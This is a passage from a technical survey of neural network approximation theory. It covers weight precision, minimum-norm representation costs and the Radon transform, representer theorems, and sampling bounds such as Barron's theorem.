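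2. Suppose that a network with L hidden layers and p parameters, none larger than T, can come within 0.01 of every target. Round the parameters to a grid so fine that the output changes by less than 0.01. The rounded networks for two different targets still have to differ, so there are at least 2²⁵ of them.

3. If the activation's slope is at most 1, changing the parameters by δ changes the output by at most a constant times T^L·δ. A grid with spacing of order ε/T^L is therefore fine enough, and each parameter has about T^(L+1)/ε possible values, up to a constant C.

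4. For a general error ε there are about 1/(4ε) pieces, and comparing the two counts gives

p·((L + 1)·log T + log(C/ε)) ≥ (log 2)/(4ε).

With p and L fixed, log T must grow in proportion to 1/ε, so halving the error doubles log T and so squares T. At an error of 0.01, log T is of order 100. If the constant of proportionality were 1, T would be e¹⁰⁰, which has 44 digits, whereas a standard 64-bit number keeps about 16.

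Li and colleagues prove the general lower bound in the same way, using covering numbers, which count how many functions it takes to come within a given distance of every function in a class. For an average error, they keep only patterns of bumps that differ in at least an eighth of the places. Their targets are functions of d inputs with values between −1 and 1 that belong to the Hölder class with exponent β, so that the function changes by at most r^β over a distance r. For networks of width N and parameter radius T, the smallest possible error for the hardest target is of order

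[N² log(eNT)]^(−β/d).

DTA networks achieve this for every T ≥ 1 and every N ≥ 2d + 3, with a fixed number of hidden layers (19 are enough for the mean-square error). At a fixed depth, no activation with a bounded slope can do better by more than a constant factor.

The formula counts the useful digits that the weights can store. A network of width N and fixed depth has about N² weights, and each holds about log(eNT) useful digits. The logarithm includes N because units can combine to act as a large weight. Adding N equal outputs multiplies their value by N, so a few layers can multiply by a power of N even if no weight exceeds 1.

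If each weight has exactly B bits, the best error is of order

[N²B]^(−β/d).

Here the lower bound comes from counting the possible networks, so it holds for practically any activation. DTA networks reach this rate for every B ≥ 2, including the two-bit case, where the only weights are −1, 0 and 1.

The table shows the exchange for one input, slopes of at most 1 and an error of 0.0001, with all constants set to 1. Both N² log(eNT) and N²B must then be about 10,000.

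| Width N | Parameter radius T | Bits per weight B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 10¹⁷³ | 400 |
| 10 | about 10⁴² | 100 |
| 20 | 1.3 billion | 25 |
| 30 | 820 | 12 |
| 46 | 1 | 5 |

Doubling the width divides the number of bits by four. The first few extra units therefore remove a very large number of bits, so there is little practical reason to use the narrowest network in the table.

The requirements in every row grow with the number of inputs. For 10 inputs and an error of 0.01, both products have to be of order 10²⁰, which is also the number of parameters that the standard rate gives. A network of fixed size therefore avoids the curse of dimensionality in its number of units, but not in the number of digits its weights need.

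### Every row learns equally well

The same exchange holds when a network has to learn the function from M noisy examples. No method can guarantee an expected squared error below the order of M^(−2β/(2β+d)) for this class, a limit that Stone established in 1982. Li and colleagues consider the DTA network that fits the examples best, or nearly so, among all those with width N and parameter radius T. Up to constants, its expected squared error is at most

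[N² log(eNT)]^(−2β/d) + N² log(eMNT)/M.

The first term is the approximation error and the second is the estimation error. More storage reduces the first and increases the second. The two balance when N² log(eNT) is of order M^(d/(2β+d)). The total then reaches Stone's limit, without the extra logarithmic factor in many earlier results for neural networks.

The condition fixes only the product, so many combinations of width and radius satisfy it. With one input, slopes of at most 1 and a trillion examples, the product should be about 10,000, and every row of the table gives a squared error of order 10⁻⁸. In the corresponding result for bits, the condition is that N²B is of order M^(d/(2β+d)). Both theorems assume that one can find a nearly best-fitting network, and Li and colleagues leave efficient training as an open problem. Networks from different rows may be equally good statistically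 but differ greatly in how hard they are to train.

### Why ReLU, sigmoid and tanh networks cannot do this

The size of a ReLU network limits how often its output can oscillate, however large its weights are. With one input, the first hidden layer of N units gives a broken line with at most N + 1 pieces. In the next layer, each unit can add at most one kink to each existing piece, so the number of pieces grows by a factor of at most N + 1. After L hidden layers of N units each, there are at most (N + 1)^L pieces. Two hidden layers of five units give at most 36 pieces, so the network cannot follow a wave that changes sign more than 36 times.

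Sigmoids are curved, so for them we can count zeros instead of linear pieces. Putting the terms of a network with one hidden layer of k logistic sigmoid units over a common denominator gives a fraction whose denominator is always positive and whose numerator is a sum of at most 2^k exponentials. Such a sum has fewer zeros than terms, because dividing by one of the exponentials and differentiating removes one term and at most one zero, and repeating this leaves a single exponential, which has no zeros. The network's output can therefore cross zero at most 2^k − 1 times.

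Yarotsky's 2021 paper uses a theorem by Khovanskii about functions that satisfy polynomial differential equations to extend this to any fixed architecture. The theorem covers tanh, softplus, the Gaussian and most other common activations. It covers the sine only on bounded intervals, because the sine has infinitely many zeros on the whole line. A sine network of fixed size with bounded weights can therefore also oscillate only a limited number of times.

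A small change to the activation can remove this limit. Li and colleagues also studied the sum of the ReLU and DTA/m, which for m = 100 differs from the ReLU by at most 0.01 everywhere. Yet for every whole number m ≥ 2, networks with this activation follow the law [N²B]^(−β/d) once N and B are above fixed minimum values. The small ripple that DTA/m adds does not fade as the input grows, and large enough weights can always make use of it.

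For the ReLU itself at a fixed depth, the best mean-square error with weights of any size is of order

[N² log(eN)]^(−β/d).

Li and colleagues take this rate, which is the DTA rate with T = 1, from earlier work on networks with 29 hidden layers and a width of at least 48d. In the table's example, ignoring constants, only the last row applies to a ReLU network, which needs a width of about 46 however large its weights are. For one input, they also cite a result that extra bits of precision stop helping once the number of bits per weight reaches a sufficiently large multiple of log(eN).

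The factor log(eN) comes from bit extraction, which stores several binary digits in one weight and uses units to recover them. For example, the weight 11/16, or 0.1011 in binary, stores the digits 1011. The k-th digit of a weight between 0 and 1 is 1 exactly when the whole part of 2^k times the weight is odd. As the weight goes from 0 to 1, this digit switches between 0 and 1 at 2^k − 1 points. A ReLU layer needs two units for each switch, one to start a steep slope and one to end it, so recovering the k-th digit takes about 2^(k+1) units. A layer of N units can therefore recover only about the first log₂N digits. A single periodic unit can produce all the switches if its input weight is of order 2^k, so in this case a larger weight replaces units.

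Maass (1994), in *Neural Nets with Superlinear VC-Dimension*, showed that weights can hold this much. Many researchers had conjectured that each weight adds only a constant amount to the number of points that a network can label in every possible way. Maass built networks of threshold units, which output 0 or 1, with two hidden layers and at most 17n² weights. These networks can label n² log₂n points in every possible way, so each weight stores, on average, a number of useful bits proportional to log n. The weights that carry the labels are whole numbers from 1 to n. Maass notes that the result also holds for sigmoid and piecewise linear activations.

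### Storage and steepness

In all these laws, the parameter radius appears only inside a logarithm because it determines how many digits a weight can hold. Limiting the radius still allows any continuous function to be approximated to any accuracy, since even at T = 1 the error of DTA networks goes to zero as the width grows.

A limit on the path norm directly restricts the function a network can compute. For example, a thousand copies of the unit [x]+, each with output weight 1, compute the function that equals 1,000x for positive x and zero otherwise. This network has a parameter radius of 1 and a path norm of 1,000. No ReLU network with one hidden layer can compute the function with a smaller path norm, because the steepest slope never exceeds the path norm. A path norm limit of 1 therefore keeps the slope at or below 1, however many units the network has and however many digits its weights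 have.

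## How large must the weights be when the number of units is unlimited?

For a function of one input, the weight norm a network needs is usually the total amount by which the function's slope changes. Savarese and colleagues proved this in 2019 for networks with one hidden layer. Ongie and colleagues then found the corresponding formula for many inputs, where some simple functions require an infinite weight norm.

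The norm in these results is half the sum of the squares of the input and output weights, excluding biases. As the first section showed, one can rescale every list of input weights to length 1 and then use Σ|aᵢ|, the sum of the absolute output weights, as the norm. All the networks below follow that convention.

The formulas below give the representation cost R(f) for functions on the whole input space. Ongie and colleagues therefore require the network to differ from f by at most ε at every input within distance 1/ε of the origin, a region that grows as the error ε shrinks.

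### Networks with infinitely many units

As the error goes to zero, the best network usually needs more and more units. In the limit, the sum over units becomes an integral:

f(x) = ∫ [w·x − b]+ dα(w, b) + c.

The bias is −b, so a unit switches on where w·x = b. α is a signed measure, which assigns positive or negative output weight to each range of directions w and offsets b. In a finite network, α consists of separate weights a₁, …, a_k, while in an infinite one it can be spread out continuously. The norm of α is its total weight, ignoring signs, and R(f) is the smallest norm among all the measures that produce f.

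For example, spreading weight evenly with density 2 over the units that switch on between 0 and 1 gives

∫ 2[x − b]+ db = x²,  for b from 0 to 1 and x between 0 and 1.

This infinite network computes x² exactly on that interval with a norm of 2. Its output is 0 to the left of 0 and follows the line 2x − 1 to the right of 1.

Units that switch on very far from the origin can make such an integral infinite even if their total weight is finite. Ongie and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the constant [−b]+ from each unit, so that each unit outputs zero at the origin.

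### The formula for one input

Savarese and colleagues proved that, for every function f of one input,

R(f) = max( ∫|f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(∞)| ),

where f′(−∞) and f′(∞) are the slopes far to the left and far to the right. The integral is the total change in slope, counting rises and falls as positive. It also makes sense for broken lines, where each kink contributes the size of its change in slope.

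With one input, a direction of length 1 is either 1 or −1, so every unit has the form [x − b]+ or [b − x]+. Let p(b) be the density of output weight at the point b on units of the first form, and q(b) the density on units of the second.

1. At its kink, the slope of [x − b]+ rises from 0 to 1, and the slope of [b − x]+ rises from −1 to 0. Both rise by 1, so f″(b) = p(b) + q(b).

2. Far to the right, only units of the form [x − b]+ are active, so f′(∞) = ∫p. Far to the left, only the others are active, so f′(−∞) = −∫q. The two slopes therefore add up to ∫(p − q).

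3. The norm is ∫(|p| + |q|). For any two numbers, |p| + |q| is the larger of |p + q| and |p − q|. The norm is therefore at least ∫|f″| and at least |f′(−∞) + f′(∞)|.

4. To reach this bound, write V for ∫|f″| and s for f′(−∞) + f′(∞). The function fixes p + q at every point, but it fixes only the total of p − q, which must be s. If |s| is at most V, set p − q = (s/V)|f″|. This is never larger in size than p + q, so the norm is V. If |s| is greater than V, give p − q the size |f″| and the sign of s everywhere, and add the missing |s| − V at any one point. Now p − q is never smaller in size than p + q, so the norm is |s|.

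Savarese and colleagues find the same optimum with a Lagrange multiplier. The table applies the formula to some small examples.

| Function | Total change in slope | Size of the sum of the outer slopes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| [x]+ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The absolute value of x | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| x | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| [4x]+ − 9[x − 1]+ | 13 | 5 | 13 |
| Tent of height 1 that reaches zero at a distance r from its peak | 4/r | 0 | 4/r |
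| x² between 0 and 1, extended in straight lines | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The straight line x has no kinks, but a ReLU network has to build it as [x]+ − [−x]+, so half its smallest possible sum of squared weights is 2. If a function's slope is zero at any point, this half-sum is just the total change in slope, and the outer slopes don't matter. The half-sum for the fourth function, which is the example from the first section, is 13. This confirms that 26 was the smallest possible sum of squares at any width.

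For x², the required norm is exactly 2, the limit of the norms of the broken lines in the second section. Continuing the function differently outside the interval cannot reduce this norm, because the slope has to rise from 0 to 2 inside the interval.

For other functions, the region does matter. When inputs are restricted to between 0 and 1, the single unit [x]+ computes x with a total weight of 1. So does 1 − [1 − x]+, which uses a different unit. *Tighter Sparse Approximation Bounds for ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) defines a norm of this kind for bounded regions with any number of inputs and shows that different infinite networks can compute the same function on such a region.

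Some continuous functions require an infinite norm, even with one input. As x approaches 0, the slope of x² sin(1/x) keeps swinging between about −1 and 1, so the slope's total change is infinite. Networks can still approximate this function to any accuracy, but their norm must grow without limit as the error approaches 0.

### Fitting data at the smallest norm

The same formula describes the networks that pass exactly through a set of data points with the smallest possible norm. For example, the points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9) lie on the curve y = x², and the straight lines between neighbouring points have slopes 1, 3 and 5. Any smooth curve through two points has, somewhere between them, the same slope as the line that joins them. The slope of every smooth fit must therefore pass through 1, 3 and 5, so it changes by at least 4 in total. A limiting argument extends this bound to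 fits with kinks. Joining the points with straight lines, which produces a linear spline, achieves the minimum.

These figures assume that the network has a linear term ax whose weight is left out of the norm, so only the total change in slope counts. Without this term, the minimum-norm fit levels off at one end, and the minimum norm for the four points is 5. Savarese and colleagues proved that, for any data set, one of the minimum-norm fits is a linear spline with suitably chosen outer slopes.

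The linear spline is usually not the only minimum-norm fit. Between x = 1 and x = 2, the slope must rise from 1 to 5, but the norm is the same whether it rises in one jump, in two jumps or gradually. *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D* (Hanin, 2021) describes all the minimum-norm fits with finitely many units. Between two neighbouring interior data points where the spline bends in opposite directions, or next to one where it does not bend, every minimum-norm fit is a straight line. Where the spline bends upwards at both points, the fit between them can be any convex broken line that stays below the spline and above the extensions of the spline's segments on either side. Where it bends downwards at both, the fit can be any concave broken line that stays above the spline and below those extensions.

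In the example, the spline bends upwards at 1 and at 2, so the fit at x = 1.5 can have any value from 1.5 to 2.5. The table compares three possibilities, including the curve x², which is a limit of broken lines.

| Fit between x = 1 and x = 2 | Value at 1.5 | Units | Cost with free biases | Cost with penalised biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2.5 | 2 | 4 | 7.30 |
| Single kink at 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 4 | 7.21 |
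| The curve x² | 2.25 | infinitely many | 4 | 7.27 |

Savarese and colleagues saw the same freedom in trained networks. They fitted ten points with two networks, one of 20 units and one of 100, using a small penalty on the weights. Both networks reached the minimum cost of 4.35, but they computed different functions.

Hanin proved that none of these fits is steeper than the function that generated the data. If that function has slopes of at most L and we know its values at m evenly spaced points between 0 and 1, every minimum-norm fit is within 2L/m of it on the whole interval. With 100 points and L = 1, the error is at most 0.02. No method that uses only these values and the limit on the slope can reduce this error bound by more than a constant factor.

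Penalising the biases removes the ambiguity. With the linear term and the constant still free, the cost becomes

∫ √(1 + x²) |f″(x)| dx,

as Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, proved. The extra factor arises because a unit with its kink at x and an input weight of 1 has a bias of size |x|, so its input weight and bias together have length √(1 + x²).

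This factor curves upwards, so replacing two upward kinks with one between them reduces the norm, which is why the single kink at 1.5 has the smallest norm in the last column of the table. Boursier and Flammarion proved that the minimum-norm fit is now always unique and, under some conditions on the data, has as few kinks as any fit can have. The norm also depends on where the function lies. It is about 2.3 for the curve x² between 0 and 1, but about 21.1 for the same curve moved to between 10 and 11. With free biases, it is 2 for both.

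### From kinks to creases

With two inputs, the graph of a ReLU unit consists of a horizontal half-plane and a sloping half-plane that meet in a crease. The crease runs along the line w·x = b to infinity in both directions. With d inputs, the crease lies along a hyperplane, a flat set of dimension d − 1.

Integrating the size of the second derivatives over the whole space does not generalise the formula, because the crease of a single unit never ends and so makes the integral infinite. The part of the crease within a distance r of the origin grows as r^(d−1). Dividing by this amount and letting r go to infinity gives a finite value for a single unit, but this limit does not equal the norm in general. Savarese and colleagues found a bump for which the limit is zero, because the bump fades away in every direction, although the infinite network that computes it has a positive norm. Scaled and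 shifted copies of the bump can fit any finite data set, so if the limit were the norm, a network could fit any such data with a norm of zero.

The correct formula must give the weight on each crease. With one input, this is easy because only the units with a kink at x affect f″(x). With more inputs, creases in every direction pass through each point, and the second derivatives give only their combined effect. Computed tomography solves a similar problem when it reconstructs the absorption at each point in the body from X-ray measurements of the total absorption along many lines.

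The mathematical tool for both problems is the Radon transform. For a function g of two inputs, it gives the integral of g along every straight line:

Rad g(w, b) = the integral of g over all points x with w·x = b.

The direction w is perpendicular to the line, and b is the line's signed distance from the origin. For example, let g be 1 inside a disc of radius 1 around the origin and 0 outside. When |b| < 1, the line crosses the disc along a chord of length 2√(1 − b²), so Rad g(w, b) = 2√(1 − b²) for every direction w. With d inputs, the integrals are over hyperplanes instead of lines.

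Ongie and colleagues derive how large the weights must be in three steps. They add a free linear term, as Hanin does, because [w·x − b]+ and its mirror image [b − w·x]+ have the same crease and differ only by a linear function and a constant. They can then split the weight on each crease equally between the two.

1. Add up the second derivatives of f in all d coordinate directions. The result is the Laplacian, Δf. At a point x, it equals the total weight on all creases through x:

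 Δf(x) = ∫ α(w, w·x) dw.

2. Recover α from these totals. A known inversion formula for the Radon transform gives

 α = −γ Rad[(−Δ)^((d+1)/2) f],  with γ = 1/(2(2π)^(d−1)).

3. Integrate the size of α over all directions and offsets:

 R(f) = γ ∫∫ |Rad[(−Δ)^((d+1)/2) f](w, b)| dw db.

With three inputs, the power (d + 1)/2 is 2, so we apply the Laplacian twice. With two inputs, it is 3/2. To define such a fractional power, we write f as a combination of waves and multiply each wave of frequency ξ by |ξ|^(d+1). Fine detail therefore requires very large weights when d is large.

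For an odd number of inputs d, we can also get the formula by integrating f over the hyperplanes perpendicular to each direction w, which gives a function of the offset b alone. We then differentiate this function d + 1 times and integrate the absolute value of the result over all offsets and directions. With one input, the function is f itself or its mirror image, so the formula again gives ∫|f″|.

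The formula applies directly to smooth functions that decay quickly enough. Ongie and colleagues extend it to all functions with a bounded slope, including finite ReLU networks. If no two units in such a network share a crease, the minimum total weight needed to represent it is Σ|aᵢ|.

Without the free linear term, the weights may need to be larger. Let G be the length of the average gradient of f over a very large sphere. The minimum weight size is then at least the larger of 2G and the value of the Radon formula, and at most their sum. With one input, it always equals the larger of the two, but with more inputs it can exceed both. For example, both quantities are 2 for |x₁| + x₂, but the minimum weight size is 4.

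### Smooth functions and narrow bumps

A network can represent a function with finite total weight if the function's derivatives up to order d + 1 have finite integrals, where d is the number of inputs. This condition covers two derivatives for one input and 101 for 100 inputs. It is sufficient but not necessary, since a single ReLU unit has a crease, and so lacks these derivatives, but has a total weight of 1 however many inputs it has.

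Ongie and colleagues show how smooth certain bump functions must be for the required weight norm to be finite. Each bump equals (1 − |x|²)^k inside the unit ball and 0 outside, and a larger k makes it join the surrounding zero more smoothly. When the number of inputs d is odd and at least three, the required norm is finite if and only if k is at least (d + 1)/2. So k = 2 is enough with three inputs but not with five, and with 101 inputs k must be at least 51.

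Once a bump is smooth enough, the total weight it needs can grow quite slowly with the number of inputs, d. For k = (d + 1)/2 + 2, it lies between d(d + 5) and 2d(d + 5), which is between 24 and 48 for three inputs and between 10,706 and 21,412 for 101. A larger k also makes the bump narrower. It falls to about a third of its height at a radius of 0.47 with three inputs, and at 0.14 with 101.

Shrinking a function towards the origin without changing its height increases the cost in inverse proportion to its width. This follows from the rescaling identity, since

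[w·(x/ε) − b]+ = (1/ε)[w·x − εb]+.

Replacing x with x/ε therefore multiplies every output weight by 1/ε. For three inputs, the bump with k = 2 requires a total weight of about 46.3 at radius 1 and about 463 at radius 0.1. The one-input tent in the table scales the same way.

This property matters for learning because, if narrow spikes needed little total weight, the fit with the least total weight to any data set would be zero everywhere except for a thin spike at each data point. Ongie and colleagues point out that this doesn't happen only because the total weight needed depends on so many derivatives. Shrinking a bump by a factor ε multiplies the integral of its derivatives of order s by ε^(d−s). With fewer than d derivatives, a spike would need almost no weight, whereas with d + 1 the weight needed grows as 1/ε.

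### Pyramids cost infinitely much

Since ReLU networks are themselves piecewise linear, one might expect piecewise-linear functions to be cheap. With two or more inputs, many of them have infinite cost. An example is the pyramid

f(x) = [1 − |x₁| − |x₂|]+,

which has height 1 at the origin and is zero outside a square.

No finite network with one hidden layer can compute the pyramid. Suppose one did, and combine any units that share a crease. Each remaining crease is a line, so far from the origin it has points that lie on no other crease. The network's slope changes at those points unless the crease has zero weight. The pyramid is flat everywhere outside the square, so every crease must have zero weight, and a network without creases cannot compute the pyramid. With one input, a finite network can compute a tent, because each kink is a single point and does not extend to infinity.

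Infinite networks are harder to rule out, because infinitely many faint creases might cancel outside the square. Ongie and colleagues proved that such cancellation is impossible for the pyramid and for most other piecewise-linear functions that vanish outside a bounded region. Their main condition is that some crease has a direction no other crease shares. A function that fails this condition can be made to meet it by slightly changing its shape. They conjectured that a continuous piecewise-linear function can be represented with finite total weight only if a finite network computes it exactly.

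McCarty (2023), in *Piecewise Linear Functions Representable with Infinite Width Shallow ReLU Neural Networks*, proved the conjecture for functions with finitely many pieces. The proof separates the weight on individual units from the weight spread continuously over infinitely many. With one input, the change in slope between two points equals the total weight of the units with kinks between them. The slope doesn't change within a straight piece, so there can be no spread-out weight there. McCarty extends the argument to more inputs by induction. It follows that, with two or more inputs, no piecewise-linear function that is zero outside a bounded region can be represented with finite total weight, unless it is zero everywhere.

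The universal approximation theorem still applies to the pyramid, but the norm of the approximating networks must grow without limit as the error goes to zero. A network with a second hidden layer avoids this growth because it can compute the pyramid exactly with a few units.

### N data points need at most N units

The cost allows infinitely many units, but fitting a finite data set never requires them. Suppose we have N distinct data points that do not all lie on one hyperplane, and we want to minimise the error on them plus a multiple of R(f), over all functions with finite cost. *Representation Costs in Data Science* (Ongie and Parhi, 2026) proves that at least one of the best functions is a network with at most N units plus a free linear function and constant. Such results are called representer theorems. *Banach Space Representer Theorems for Neural Networks and Ridge Splines* (Parhi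 and Nowak, 2020) gave an early one for networks with one hidden layer.

The limit of N comes from geometry in N dimensions.

1. Each unit has one output at each data point. These N outputs form a list, which we can treat as a point in N-dimensional space. Include the negative of each list as well, since output weights can be negative.

2. Take a best function, leave out its linear part and constant, and call the cost R. Its values at the data points are R times a weighted average of these lists.

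3. By Carathéodory's theorem, any weighted average of points in N dimensions is also a weighted average of at most N + 1 of them. If it lies on the boundary of the set of all such averages, N are enough.

4. The average does lie on the boundary. If it were inside, we could move it outwards and use a smaller R to get the same values, but R is already as small as possible.

A network with N units can match an infinite network's values at N data points with the same penalty on its weights. For 1,000 data points, a width of 1,000 is enough, however many inputs the network has. If training a network with at least N units finds the true minimum of the error plus the weight penalty, the result is also optimal among all infinite networks.

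The theorem applies only to the data points, so the network with N units can differ between them from the infinite network it replaces. Other best functions, such as the curve x² in the example with four points, may need more than N units.

### Why this is not a kernel method

Kernel methods, an older family of learning methods, have a similar theorem. They also minimise a norm over an infinite-dimensional space of functions, and the best function is again a sum with one term per data point. Fitting a kernel method chooses only the coefficients of these terms, because the data points and a fixed formula, the kernel, determine the rest. Fitting a network also chooses the direction and offset of each unit.

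Ongie and colleagues proved that no choice of kernel can reproduce the cost R. A kernel norm comes from an inner product, so it satisfies the parallelogram law:

‖f + g‖² + ‖f − g‖² = 2‖f‖² + 2‖g‖².

Let f and g be two ReLU units with different creases. Each has norm 1, and both f + g and f − g have norm 2. The left-hand side of the parallelogram law, ‖f + g‖² + ‖f − g‖², is then 4 + 4 = 8, but the right-hand side, 2‖f‖² + 2‖g‖², is 2 + 2 = 4.

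The difference affects which functions have a small penalty. If we fix the input weights and penalise the sum of the squared output weights, we get a kernel method. Splitting an output weight of 1 equally among k similar units then reduces the penalty from 1 to 1/k, so minimising the penalty tends to spread weight over many units. When the input weights are also free and penalised, the penalty becomes the sum of the absolute output weights. This stays at 1 after the split, so a function that depends on a few sharp creases can have a small penalty.

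### A general construction

Ongie and Parhi treat both kinds of cost as cases of one construction, which starts with any model whose parameters determine a function and any cost for those parameters.

1. Assign to each function the smallest cost of any parameters that produce it exactly. For x² on an interval this is infinite, because no finite ReLU network computes a curve.

2. Extend the cost to limits. If a sequence of model functions converges to f, their costs may approach some value, and the new cost of f is the smallest such value. For x² this is 2.

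3. Collect all the functions whose new cost is finite. Ongie and Parhi call this collection the native space of the model.

For ReLU networks with one hidden layer and a free linear term, the construction again gives the Radon formula. With a squared kernel norm as the penalty, it gives the usual function space of a kernel method. Ongie and Parhi also state conditions under which minimising over parameters gives the same minimum value as minimising over the native space. This equality connects training a finite network to the optimisation problem over infinite ones.

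R is a norm on the native space, except that it is zero for linear functions and constants. Placing two networks with one hidden layer side by side and adding their outputs gives a network for f + g, so R(f + g) is at most R(f) + R(g). Multiplying every weight and bias of the hidden units by √2 doubles both their output and their cost, so R(2f) = 2R(f). Together, these properties imply that R of the average of two functions is at most the average of their R values. Fitting data is therefore a convex problem in the native space, even though it is not convex in the network's weights.

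## Does a small norm mean few units, and do few units mean a small norm?

If a function has a small representation cost, a network with a moderate number of units can approximate it, and a random sampling argument gives the number. The converse is false, since three units are enough to compute functions with arbitrarily large representation cost.

### Drawing units at random

If each unit's input weights in a network with one hidden layer are rescaled to length 1, the norm R is the sum of the absolute output weights. As Savarese and colleagues point out, the network's function is then, apart from a constant, R times an average of units, some of them with a minus sign. This average can be estimated from a random sample of the units, and the number of draws needed does not depend on how many units the original network has. The argument comes from Bernard Maurey. In *Sharp Bounds on the Approximation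 Rates, Metric Entropy, and n-widths*, Siegel and Xu (2021) credit Jones with first applying it to cosine units and Barron with applying it to sigmoids.

Suppose that f = Σ aᵢuᵢ, where Σ|aᵢ| = R and every unit uᵢ has output between 0 and 1 on the input region.

1. Draw one unit at random, choosing uᵢ with probability |aᵢ|/R. Give it an output weight of R if aᵢ is positive and −R if it is negative. At each input x, the expected output is then Σ aᵢuᵢ(x), which is f(x).

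2. Make n independent draws and average them. The result is a network with n units, each with an output weight of R/n or −R/n, and its expected output is still f(x).

3. A single draw never exceeds R in size, so its variance is at most R². The variance of the average is at most R²/n, and this is the expected squared error at x.

4. The bound holds at every x, so the expected mean-square error over the region is also at most R²/n. At least one sample does no worse than the expected value, and that sample is the network we want.

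A root-mean-square error of ε therefore requires at most R²/ε² units. The argument also covers infinite networks, where one draws units from the measure α instead of a finite list. Sampling doesn't increase the norm, because the absolute output weights of the sampled network still sum to R.

Parkinson and colleagues prove a version in which biases count towards the norm. Any width above 3R²/ε² is enough, and the sum of squares is at most twice the smallest possible value for f. They use this result to turn depth separations in width into depth separations in norm.

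*Tighter Sparse Approximation Bounds for ReLU Neural Networks* gives a similar bound for the largest error. On a region that fits inside a ball of radius r, the error is at most rR/√n at every point if the network also has a free linear term.

### Why the bound is loose for x²

The function x² between 0 and 1 is twice the average of the units [x − b]+ with b between 0 and 1, so R = 2. For an error of 0.01, the sampling bound is 4/0.0001 = 40,000 units. Joining points on the curve with five straight lines requires five units and keeps even the largest error at 0.01.

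Some of this gap comes from step 3, which treats every draw as if it could be as far off as R. For x² we can compute the variance exactly, which gives an expected mean-square error of 2/(15n), so about 1,330 random units are enough. The rest comes from drawing the biases independently, which leaves too many kinks in some parts of the interval and too few in others. If we instead cut the interval into n equal pieces and draw one bias from each, the mean-square error falls to about 1/(6n³), and 12 units are enough.

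Spreading the units out in this way helps less when there are more inputs. A unit with d inputs is specified by a direction and an offset, which together take d numbers. Cutting the set of all units into n cells therefore gives cells with sides of about n^(−1/d). Two units from the same cell differ by at most a constant times this amount, so drawing one unit from each cell reduces the error from order n^(−1/2) to order n^(−1/2 − 1/d).

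Siegel and Xu improve on this by using the way a unit changes as its direction and offset change. In each cell they fix a few units and approximate all the others by interpolating between them. For ReLUs, the interpolation is exact except in a narrow strip near the creases. Its root-mean-square error on a cell of side r is therefore of order r^(3/2) instead of r. Only this remainder has to be sampled, and the error becomes a constant times

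R·n^(−1/2 − 3/(2d)).

Earlier work obtained the same exponent for ReLUs with a different method, but the interpolation method also covers units that output a power of the ReLU. The table gives the number of units for an error of 0.01 and a norm of 1, with all constants set to 1.

| Inputs | Independent draws | One draw per cell | With interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 22 | 10 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 250 | 100 |
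| 10 | 10,000 | 2,200 | 1,200 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 8,300 | 7,600 |

With 100 inputs, a million cells amount to barely more than one cell along each dimension, so placing the units carefully gains almost nothing. Siegel and Xu warn that the actual constants, which depend on the number of inputs, may be quite large.

### What sampling gains with many inputs

The exponent 1/2 does not depend on the number of inputs, but R may. For the smooth bumps of the previous section, R is at most 2d(d + 5) with d inputs. For a maximum error of 0.01 in the unit ball, the bound is 40,000·d²(d + 5)² units, or 23 million for 3 inputs and 4.6 trillion for 101. These networks are very large, but the bound grows as the fourth power of d, not exponentially.

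The advantage comes from choosing the units to suit the target. Suppose we fix n functions in advance and fit only their coefficients, as a kernel method does. Siegel and Xu prove that, whichever functions we fix, the root-mean-square error for the hardest function of norm 1 is at least of order n^(−3/(2d)). With d = 10 inputs, an error of 0.01 takes about 22 trillion fixed functions but only 1,200 chosen units, again ignoring constants. *Sharp Lower Bounds on the Approximation Rate of Shallow Neural Networks* (2021) also concludes that networks are much more efficient than linear methods for functions of bounded norm.

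For smooth targets there is no such advantage. Siegel (2023), in *Optimal Approximation of Zonoids and Uniform Approximation by Shallow Neural Networks*, uses the fact that a function on a bounded region has finite norm if its derivatives up to order (d + 3)/2 have finite mean squares. For s = (d + 3)/2, the classical rate n^(−s/d) is n^(−1/2 − 3/(2d)). This rate looks independent of the number of inputs, d, because the smoothness it assumes grows with d. But functions of bounded norm also include ones with sharp creases in any direction, which have far fewer than (d + 3)/2 derivatives. Choosing the units gives an advantage for these functions.

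### Barron's theorem

Barron's 1993 theorem applies the sampling argument to sigmoid units. He measured a function by its frequencies. Write f as a combination of waves, where the wave with frequency vector ξ has amplitude |f̂(ξ)|, and define

C = ∫ |ξ| |f̂(ξ)| dξ.

The constant C is the total amplitude of the function's waves, each weighted by its frequency. On a ball of radius 1, Barron proved that n sigmoid units achieve a root-mean-square error of order C/√n for any number of inputs. The proof approximates the waves with step functions, and the step functions with sigmoids.

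1. A wave varies in only one direction, so inside the ball it is a function of a single number t between −1 and 1. If its amplitude is A, its slope is at most A|ξ|. A staircase whose steps have a total height of at most 2A|ξ| can follow it as closely as one likes.

2. Adding up the staircases for all the waves makes f, apart from a constant, at most 2C times an average of signed steps.

3. Each step outputs either 0 or 1, so the sampling argument applies. It gives a network of n steps with an error of at most 2C/√n.

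4. Replace every step with a sigmoid that is steep enough to make the extra error negligible.

For the bell-shaped function e^(−|x|²/2) with 100 inputs, C is the average Euclidean length of a vector of 100 independent standard normal numbers, which is just under 10. Reaching an error of 0.01 therefore takes at most about 4 million sigmoid units.

The input weights go to infinity in the last step, and Savarese and colleagues object that Barron did not analyse how fast the norm of the whole network grows. If the inputs are spread evenly over the ball, input weights of order n are enough to keep the extra error to order C/√n, but even then the sum of their squares is of order n³.

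For counting sigmoid units, this growth does no harm, because the sampling argument needs only a bound on each unit's output.

For ReLUs, a bound on the heights of the steps does not bound the total weight, because a ReLU network builds a steep step as λ[t]+ − λ[t − 1/λ]+, which has a total weight of 2λ. Some functions with a small C even require infinite total weight. One example with a single input is the sum of cos(2ᵏx)/(2ᵏk²) over k = 1, 2, 3, …. Its C is Σ 1/k², or about 1.64, but its slope swings so often that the total change in slope is infinite on every interval.

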